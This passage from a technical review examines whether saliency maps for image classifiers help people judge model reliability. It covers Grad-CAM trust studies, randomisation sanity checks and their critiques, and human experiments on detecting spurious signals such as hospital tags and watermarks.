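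To study trust, Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and shallower network, after training both further on PASCAL VOC. VGG-16 reached a mean average precision of 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20. Mean average precision is the average, across categories, of a score for how consistently the network ranks photographs that contain the category above those that don't.

The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not tell from the predictions which network was more reliable. They showed 54 workers the predicted category and a map from each network, and asked which network was more reliable. Workers answered on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) through 0 (equally reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). Each network appeared as "model 1" about half the time. Because workers compared two networks, as in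 the LIME study of two text classifiers, a general tendency to approve could not affect the result.

The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Workers preferred the more accurate network, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps can help people trust a model that generalises better.

However, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed completely at separating classes, still produced an average preference for VGG-16 almost four-fifths as large as Guided Grad-CAM's. If people needed class-discriminative maps to judge networks, that average should have been close to zero. Most of the preference for VGG-16 must therefore have come from something in the pictures unrelated to the class.

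One possible explanation is picture quality. In the analysis by Nie and colleagues, the number of filters needed to redraw a picture to a given accuracy grows with the size of the filters. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and AlexNet's has 96 filters of 11 by 11. With three colour channels, each filter has 27 numbers in VGG-16 and 363 in AlexNet. By this formula, AlexNet would need about 13 times as many filters to redraw the picture equally well, but it has only one and a half times as many. The formula is for random networks with one convolutional layer, so it can only suggest an explanation. But if it roughly holds for trained networks, VGG-16's design would give it crisper Guided Backpropagation maps even if it were badly trained.

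A more favourable explanation is that training also makes the maps cleaner. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 one stage at a time, the maps lost more of the background as more convolutional layers were trained. A network with better features might therefore produce a cleaner map of the object, and workers who preferred it would have been responding to a real sign of quality. The Grad-CAM study can't separate these explanations. The extra 0.27 from Guided Grad-CAM is ambiguous in the same way, because multiplying by the Grad-CAM map also removes background.

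The more basic problem is that the study used only one pair of networks. With 54 workers, it can show reliably how people respond to this pair, but it provides very little evidence about whether more accurate networks generally have more convincing maps. Even if the appeal of a network's maps were unrelated to its accuracy, the more accurate of two networks would have the more appealing maps half the time. Testing for a connection would take many pairs, including some in which the weaker network produces the crisper maps. Another option is to use pairs of networks with the same design and handicap one network in each pair, as Jacovi and colleagues propose.

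Selvaraju and colleagues had the material for a test of the latter kind. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 image-search results for each. In those results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so gender was a spurious signal. The network did well on validation images but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%, and its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. Both networks classified one photograph of a nurse correctly, and only the maps showed that the first network had used the face.

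This difference is more relevant than the one between VGG-16 and AlexNet. Here the two networks had the same design, and one had a known defect in a place anyone could recognise. But the researchers themselves were the viewers, and they present the case as a proof of concept. They did not measure how many crowd workers would have noticed the defect, or how many would have suspected the retrained network of having it too.

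### Rudin's husky and flute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that knowing which part of a picture a network uses does not reveal how the network uses it. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one showing the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, and both highlight the dog. A viewer who saw only the husky map would think the network had good reasons for its answer, even though essentially the same map would also justify the absurd answer "transverse flute".

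Rudin adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class when they demonstrate their methods. If the maps for every class are alike, this practice makes the explanation and the network look better than they are, even if the network is always wrong. She concludes that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions.

The obvious reply is that some methods do separate classes. Ordinary gradient maps change with the class, as Nie and colleagues showed. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested a wide range of methods by arranging four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and making a map for one of the classes. Their score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

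L = (positive attribution in the right cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer as usual, localises well on this test. Methods that trace the gradient back to the pixels do poorly. Rao and colleagues argue that much of this gap comes from the choice of layer, since Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network. When they applied the methods to the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

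This answers part of Rudin's objection. Some methods do produce different maps for husky and flute, and a researcher can check a method before relying on it. But every grid in the test contains an object of the class being explained. Rudin's photograph contains no flute, so a flute map that has to highlight something can only highlight the dog. Rao and colleagues also used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Even so, in one grid containing two breeds of dog, the map for either breed highlighted both dogs because of their shared features.

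Grad-CAM's own results include a case that supports Rudin. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner" and less than one in a quadrillion to "tiger cat". The "tiger cat" map still highlighted the cat, and the map for the dog's breed still highlighted the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it is a warning for anyone deciding whether to trust the network. Grad-CAM maps depend on how the class score would respond to changes, and they are usually rescaled for display, so their brightness does not show how high the score is. A viewer who saw only the "tiger cat" map could not know that the network had given that class almost no probability.

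Maps for similar classes can coincide even without tampering. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. It made 88 errors on the test images, giving the wrong species an average probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.20. In these photographs, the maps for the right and wrong species highlighted the same patch of bark. The patch was a sensible one to use, but the network misclassified it, and the seven-by-seven maps were too coarse to show individual cracks. Listing the two most probable species would have included the right one for roughly three-quarters of the errors.

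### Adding "None of them" to the choices

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test of class identification with newer models and addresses objects that aren't in the picture. It examines vision-language models such as CLIP, which convert a picture and a piece of text into lists of numbers called embeddings and score how well the two match. A user can enter any word, including the name of an absent object. In that case, the map often highlights an object that is present, such as a dog when the user enters "sheep".

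Bilgiç and colleagues derive this from the geometry of the embeddings. Let a_dog and a_sheep be the text embeddings, each of length one, with an angle θ between them. The sheep embedding then splits into a part that points in the dog direction and a remainder r at right angles to it:

a_sheep = cos θ · a_dog + r

Many saliency methods for these models are linear in the text embedding, at least approximately, so the map V splits in the same way:

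V_sheep = cos θ · V_dog + V_r

The sheep map contains a fainter copy of the dog map unless cos θ is zero. Across all pairs of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cos θ averaged 0.59 and its minimum was about 0.10. This is one possible explanation of how an absurd class can get a reasonable-looking map, although Rudin's example did not come from a model of this type. The explanation is only partial, since the similarity of two concepts correlated with the amount of false highlighting at between 0.18 and 0.35 for the five methods in the study.

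To fix this, they subtract from the sheep embedding whatever it shares with a list of other concepts, then compute the map from the remainder. To test whether this helps people, they made 1,500 heatmaps from 50 photographs, each showing at least two kinds of object. For each photograph, they made heatmaps for two objects that were present and one that was not, using five saliency methods with and without the correction. They recruited 200 participants from 21 countries, who each identified the class the model was focusing on in about 30 heatmaps. The choices were the two objects in the picture and "None of them", so guessing would be right a third of the time.

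The correction and a better choice of saliency method both made participants more accurate, and both effects were far too large to be chance. From the published test statistics, one can estimate that the method accounted for about 15% of the variation in accuracy that the correction did not explain, and the correction for about 7% of what the method did not explain. The corresponding figures for participants' confidence were only 4% and 2%. Confidence seems to have followed the quality of the heatmaps much less closely than accuracy did, which suggests that viewers may not know when a map has misled them.

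Two features of the design limit what the improvement means. First, the concepts subtracted for each photograph were just the three objects that the researchers had asked about, so the correction used information about the picture's contents that would not normally be available. In separate tests without human viewers, more general lists also improved the maps. Second, the study's "trust" measure is participants' rating, after they had learned the right answer, of how well the heatmap helped them understand it. This measures satisfaction with a map. Participants never had to judge whether a model was reliable, so the study updates the 2017 test of class identification but has no counterpart to the comparison of VGG-16 with AlexNet.

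A "sheep" map that highlights the dog may accurately show that the model partly confuses the two. The model's score for "sheep" is linear in the text embedding, so it splits into the same two parts as the map, and the dog in the picture raises it. Bilgiç and colleagues tested whether the corrected maps still picked out the pixels that the original, uncorrected scores depended on, and found that they did so about as well as before or better. But for someone deciding whether to rely on a model to find sheep, it is useful to know that dogs raise its sheep score, and the correction is designed to remove that information from the map.

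## Maps that barely change when the model is destroyed

The crowd workers who preferred VGG-16's maps to AlexNet's may have noticed signs of better training, or they may have liked the crisper pictures that VGG-16's design produces. One way to separate the effects of training and design is to keep a network's design but remove what it has learned. If the map then stays the same, nobody can use it to judge the training. Adebayo and colleagues tried this on a range of methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared the maps numerically and inspected them themselves instead of using a panel of viewers.

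### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test started with a trained network and its map for a picture. The researchers replaced the weights of the last layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and made the map again. They then randomised the layer before it as well, and continued back through the network until no learned weights were left. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were, to find out which layers a map depends on.

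In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 may carry the label "8", and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. The network can do this only by memorising individual pictures, and on new ones it does no better than guessing. They compare this network's maps with those of a properly trained one. This test is closer to what a viewer might face in practice, because the bad network has been trained and scores very well on its training data.

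### Rank correlation and structural similarity

To measure how much a map had changed, Adebayo and colleagues relied mainly on two numbers. For Spearman's rank correlation, one ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. With n pixels and no ties, where dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

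The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches at the same position in maps A and B and averages the results. For one pair of patches,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first factor drops when one patch is brighter overall than the other, and the second drops when their light and dark areas don't line up. Identical patches score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. To check the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise, and both measures were almost exactly 0.

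| Method | What happened as the weights became random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients | The signs changed, but the picture looked much the same | Depends on the measure |

In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The trained network's Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network of the same design with completely random weights. These maps would not have helped anyone decide whether to trust the age estimates.

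Guided Grad-CAM failed even though it best helped people recognise which class a map belonged to, so a method's maps can distinguish classes while depending very little on the model's training. Grad-CAM passed partly because of the choice of measure. By SSIM alone, its maps from Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Why the picture survives

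Guided Backpropagation failed because it mostly reproduces the input image. When Nie and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 with random weights, the map for a photograph of a tabby cat showed every fine detail. Training the later layers, which compute the class scores, made almost no difference to the maps. A network could therefore lose its ability to classify without visibly changing its map.

The redrawing depends on each filter covering only a small patch of the image. In a network whose units each connect to every pixel, Guided Backpropagation produced noise. Even 70,000 such units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

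Adebayo and colleagues give a related reason why edges appear so often in saliency maps. They analyse a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ,

where k and m run from −1 to 1, w holds the filter's nine weights, and a is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the values of a are the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edge shows up in the map even though the filter is random.

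They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier and no training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, particularly those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Its marks also fell on the object, because objects have edges. A viewer who already knows that the network answered "bird" may see the outline of a bird and take it as the reason for the answer.

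The resemblance alone proves little, because a good bird classifier might rely on the bird's outline. It counts against the maps only together with the first test, in which the outline remained after the network had lost everything it had learned about birds.

### Integrated Gradients: new numbers, same picture

Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, usually black, so the map partly reproduces the picture itself. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and their average gradients are 2, −1 and 1 in a trained network and −1, 2 and −2 in a random one. The products are 0, −0.1 and 0.9 for the trained network and 0, 0.2 and −1.8 for the random one. A heatmap that ignores signs and scales its brightest pixel to full brightness will look identical for both, and the rank correlation between the two maps is 1. With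 the signs included, it is −1. In a real picture with thousands of pixels, the two networks' signs agree about half the time by chance, so the signed correlation is close to 0.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of Inception v3 in stages, starting from the top. The signed correlation between the original and new saliency maps fell to zero almost immediately, but the shape of the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the maps several stages later. They also thought an analyst could mistake the maps of a useless network, trained on shuffled labels, for legitimate ones.

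In *A Note About* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already replied to an earlier, shorter version of this work. They blamed the apparent insensitivity on the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted black pixels. Those pixels always score zero and make up nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they left those pixels out, the unsigned correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, about the same as the 0.42 correlation between two random gradients multiplied by the same digit. They recommended displaying positive and negative scores separately, but agreed that people see the pictures, not the numbers, and that researchers still had to find out how viewers interpret the difference.

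In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input. The maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was about half that of maps made with the multiplication. The standard map therefore contains information about the model, but the input picture makes it hard to see. They advise comparing maps made with and without the multiplication.

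### What the workers may have seen in VGG-16

The crowd workers who preferred VGG-16 to AlexNet saw maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed the randomisation tests. Their preference does not contradict those results, because the tests change the weights and keep the architecture the same, whereas the workers compared networks that differed in both. Adebayo and colleagues say a map that does not depend on the weights may still reflect the architecture.

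So the workers may have responded mainly to VGG-16's architecture, or to clearer pictures, and not to its higher accuracy. This is an inference from two separate studies, since neither varied both architecture and training and showed people the resulting maps. A study could test it by showing people maps from a trained VGG-16 next to maps from a copy with random weights. If they preferred the trained model much less strongly than the workers preferred VGG-16 to AlexNet, most of the original effect would have come from the architecture.

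### Objections to the tests, and repairs

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of the randomization test depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight that digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too, so we can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

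They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would differ from the map of an untrained network. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks but highlighted both the espresso and the baboon for a random network. It therefore passed this test, as did the ordinary gradient.

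The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, but it matters for judging trustworthiness because a network that relies on the wrong one of two objects has the same kind of defect as one that relies on hospital markers. Guided Backpropagation might have exposed that defect on these tasks. The original failure shows that Guided Backpropagation can hide that a network has lost everything it learned, though it does not always do so.

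A different criticism concerns the measurement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score, because noise has no covariance with other maps and its SSIM with them is therefore near zero. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they score so well.

Randomising from the top down also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark before and after the later layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer with such a connection in a ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the map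 should not have changed much.

Binder and colleagues also ranked methods by blurring the regions that each map scored highest and measuring how far the network's output fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. One possible reason is that detailed parts of a photograph usually matter to any competent network, so a method can find them without using much of what this particular network has learned. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

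Hedström, Weber and colleagues (*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. The first was to average each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. This made the gradient look considerably less sensitive to the weights and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so the noise that averaging removes explains little of the gap.

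The second repair does without similarity measures. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ from the share pᵢ in each bin, and reports the relative increase once every layer is random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

Entropy is low when most scores fall in a few bins and high when they are spread out. A map that depends on the network should become more disordered as the network does. None of the ten methods was best on every task.

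Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the maps instead, by multiplying the gradient by the input for every class and letting the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel stays in the "cat" map only if its score for "cat" is the highest positive score of any class, or the lowest negative one. In a random network, every class is about equally likely to win a pixel, so with 1,000 classes each class's map should be almost empty. On VGG-19, randomising any single layer left the map nearly blank, a difference anyone could see without a similarity measure. However, a network that reads hospital markers has still learned something, so its map would not be blank.

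Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026, and the results vary with the network, the task and the measure. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that identifies crop diseases. After the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation between the new and original Grad-CAM maps was 0.39, compared with almost zero for the chest X-ray networks described earlier. The correlation was 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. In the 2018 test with shuffled labels, however, SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially.

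*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that how much a map seems to change depends on how similarity is measured. After full randomisation, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the two maps are proportional. Yet the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, which is about chance. A smooth map with no negative values can score high on cosine similarity even when its brightest areas, where a viewer is most likely to look, have moved.

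Few of these papers relate their numbers to what people can see. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) does, using a cut-off from earlier work on perceived similarity. It treats a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99, so even a slight difference counts.

### Different maps from equally accurate models

Even a large, obvious difference between two maps may be unrelated to quality. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic an AI-generated picture looks to people, using 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. They froze the weights of six networks already trained for other purposes and added a small network to each that learned to predict the average rating. They trained each added network ten times from different random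 starts.

Copies built on the same network had similar Grad-CAM maps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Much of this agreement came from the frozen features that all ten copies shared. Agreement between different networks was at most moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. A third method, which covers small squares of the picture and records how the prediction changes, gave correlations near zero for every pair except VGG-16 and VGG-19.

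Two of the networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, were almost equally accurate, with predictions that correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. A viewer who compared their maps from the third method would probably see clear differences and might pick a favourite, but that choice would be little help in judging which network predicted better. The two networks may still have given different answers for some pictures, so some of the differences between their maps may reflect what each had learned.

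VGG-16 and VGG-19 produced Grad-CAM maps that consistently differed from those of the other four networks, probably because they relied on different information. Their predictions mostly followed the technical quality of the pictures. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for separate ratings of picture quality, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was only 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.03 for VGG-19. EfficientNetB3's correlation was slightly lower than either's before this adjustment, but 0.20 after it. The researchers discovered the VGG networks' reliance on picture quality from the quality ratings, not from the maps.

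## Asking people to approve or reject defective dog classifiers

The randomisation tests show whether damaging a network changes its maps. That change matters to someone deciding whether to use the network only if it leads them to reject the damaged network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to make this decision.

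Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds of dog at a time, each with the model's prediction and a saliency map, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also picked a reason from a list of four or wrote their own. The maps came from the ordinary gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad.

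SmoothGrad is an attempt to clean up the speckled look of gradient maps. It makes N copies of a picture x, adds different random noise nᵢ to each, and averages their gradient maps:

M(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇S_c(x + nᵢ).

The study used 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the range of pixel values. Speckles that change from copy to copy mostly cancel out, and regions that matter in every copy stay bright.

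### Four defects, three of them obvious from the predictions

The researchers trained networks to recognise ten breeds and compared a normal one with four defective cases:

- a network trained on randomly shuffled labels
- a network whose last layer they had reset to random weights
- a normal network applied to breeds it had never learned
- a network trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs

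Shuffled labels, a reset layer and unfamiliar breeds lead to wrong answers, which anyone who knows dogs can spot without a saliency map. The network that had learned backgrounds was harder to detect because participants saw it applied to dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, where it would normally name the right breed.

The table gives the median rating for three of the models.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
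|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The last row probably has two values in the wrong order. The appendix gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31 there, but if the median were 2, the mean would have to be at least 1.5.)

Participants rejected the shuffled-label network most firmly, and overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as the reason. Predictions were also the reason they gave for rejecting the network with the reset layer and in the case of the unfamiliar breeds, where they rarely cited the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on predictions, even when they could see the maps.

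Relying on the predictions was sensible, since a tester who sees a model call a pug a Saint Bernard doesn't need to study a heatmap. But it means the experiment could not show whether maps help people detect three of the four defects, because the participants already had better evidence. The researchers add that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about.

### Noticing the wrong background without rejecting the model

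The background-reliant network is the best test of the maps. For all three kinds of map, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues interpret this variation as uncertainty, in contrast to the clear rejection of the other defective models.

Two of the methods look better when judged by average rating. With gradient maps, the average fell from 3.88 for the normal network to 2.35 for the background-reliant one, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With Integrated Gradients it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05, so those maps did not help people tell the two networks apart.

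The gradient and SmoothGrad maps probably influenced people, because ratings of the defective network fell with those maps but not with Integrated Gradients. All three conditions used the same kind of picture, so the oddness of a pug pasted onto a highway probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. The study had no condition without maps, so the size of the maps' influence is uncertain. Its significance tests also compared the three kinds of map for each network, but assessing calibrated trust requires comparing the sound and defective networks for each kind of map.

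People could not be expected to notice some defects, such as mislabelled training pictures, by looking at the maps. In a separate test without human viewers, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures for a network that tells birds from dogs. They then compared the map for a mislabelled picture with the map for the same picture from a network that had learned its correct label. The two maps were similar for every method they tried, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99.

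### Explaining with concepts and with training pictures

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues then tested what happens when nobody tells the viewer what to look for. A spurious signal is known if the viewer has heard of it or suspects it, and unknown otherwise. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They tested SmoothGrad and two kinds of explanation that are not saliency maps.

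TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as floppy ears or a hospital tag. The user collects pictures that show the concept and others that don't, and runs both sets through the network. One layer's responses to each picture form a list of numbers, h. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of lists, and its weights, v, point in the direction of the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is then

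∇ₕS_k(h) · v,

which is the rate at which the class score changes as the layer's responses move in that direction. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive.

The other method finds influential examples, the training pictures that most affected the network's answer to a new picture. It estimates how the error on the new picture would change if the network gave a particular training picture slightly more weight and trained again. Retraining for every picture would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation:

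I(x_t, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ).

Here x_t is the new picture, xᵢ is the training picture, and ℓ is the error. The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the error as those weights change. The viewer sees the highest-ranked training pictures and has to work out what they have in common. If they all have a hospital tag in the corner, the network may be relying on the tag.

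Both methods depend on what the user first chooses to examine. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to test. Influential examples reveal a tag only if the new picture has a tag too. The same is true of a saliency map, which must also be for the class that the network associates with the tag.

### What a warning did to the ratings

The human study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and told one group about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5, this time for deployment. Some saw only predictions, as a control. The table gives the median ratings.

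| | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people to reject the spurious model without a warning, and only TCAV did with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are ineffective for detecting unknown spurious signals, and that people struggle to detect even a known signal with most of them.

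TCAV probably did best with a known signal because someone who suspects a tag can look up the score for "tag" directly. With SmoothGrad, the same person has to decide whether a bright patch is bright enough to matter, and with influential examples they have to find the common feature themselves.

However, the medians suggest that the warning made people who saw TCAV scores stricter, not better at telling the models apart. In signal detection terms, it seems to have changed their criterion and not their sensitivity. They rated the normal model one point above the spurious one with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which took the spurious model from "unsure" to "reject". People who saw SmoothGrad maps also rated the normal model one point higher with or without the warning, so by this measure they told the models apart as well as people who saw TCAV scores.

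Influential examples produced no gap between the ratings of the normal and spurious models. Without a warning, they lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3 compared with the control, and lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount. If the study had not included a normal model, the spurious model's lower rating would have looked like a success.

Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point gap could reflect a large or small difference. Still, not rejecting the model is different from being unable to tell the models apart, and the table supports the first finding much better than the second.

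### Three measures of similarity

The researchers also measured how far the explanations differed before showing them to anyone. They added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to pictures of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then calculated the SSIM of three pairs of saliency maps. The values below are for SmoothGrad on the dog pictures.

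| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Spurious model's map of a picture with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | The map reveals the signal | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | Both models' maps of a picture without the signal | The map gives no warning | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of a picture with the signal | The normal model looks spurious too | 0.64 | 0.56 |

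The first row shows that the maps pick out a tag fairly well but mostly miss a blurred background. A blur has no outline, and even a viewer who saw the background highlighted might not connect that with the blur.

The false alarms are a more serious problem. The researchers also compared the normal model's map of a tagged picture with the ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.73, almost the same as the spurious model's 0.76. With ordinary gradient maps, the normal model scored higher than the spurious one, 0.76 against 0.71. A viewer who rejected every model whose map highlighted the tag would therefore reject many sound ones.

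The "cause for concern" values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that maps of ordinary pictures do not reveal the defect. But on their own scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the two models' maps of the same dog differed considerably. There is no baseline for how similar the maps would be from two normal networks trained from different random starting points. If that baseline is also about 0.4, a viewer can learn nothing from the difference between the normal and spurious models' maps. If it is much higher, the maps do contain a sign of the defect, though perhaps not one that people can recognise.

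A standard quality check for influential examples was similarly misleading. It measures how many of the highest-ranked training pictures belong to the same class as the new picture, on the theory that pictures of the same class should be relevant to a good network's prediction. The spurious networks scored better than the normal one. All the tagged training pictures belonged to one class, so a network that had learned the tag could look unusually consistent.

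### A watermark that lights up in every model

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment on false alarms in *Feature salience*. They revisited a famous demonstration in which a saliency map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, apparently because the network relied on it. They asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

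They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark partly covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark, and their area under the curve (0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

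For each map, the researchers divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole picture. The presence or absence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's training explained at most 3%. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark strongly, even for networks that had never seen one in training, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

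A network might need to detect a watermark that carries no information in order to discount it and recognize the animal underneath. A map that highlights the watermark would then be accurate, but it would not be evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, since the networks trained without watermarks gave similar maps.

The experiment did not include Grad-CAM. It also ignored the sign of the scores, so a viewer who could see whether the watermark counted for "dog" or for "cat" might do better than these figures. Even so, it weakens the many published examples in which a researcher finds a bright watermark and checks nothing else. A researcher can't tell whether the brightness indicates a defect without a sound model's map of the same picture.

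### A classifier that reads explanations

If people fail to tell two models' explanations apart, either the explanations contain no usable difference or people miss it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which by replacing the person with a program.

For each of three spurious signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They made explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. If the classifier were tested on the same networks it was trained on, it could succeed by memorising their quirks.

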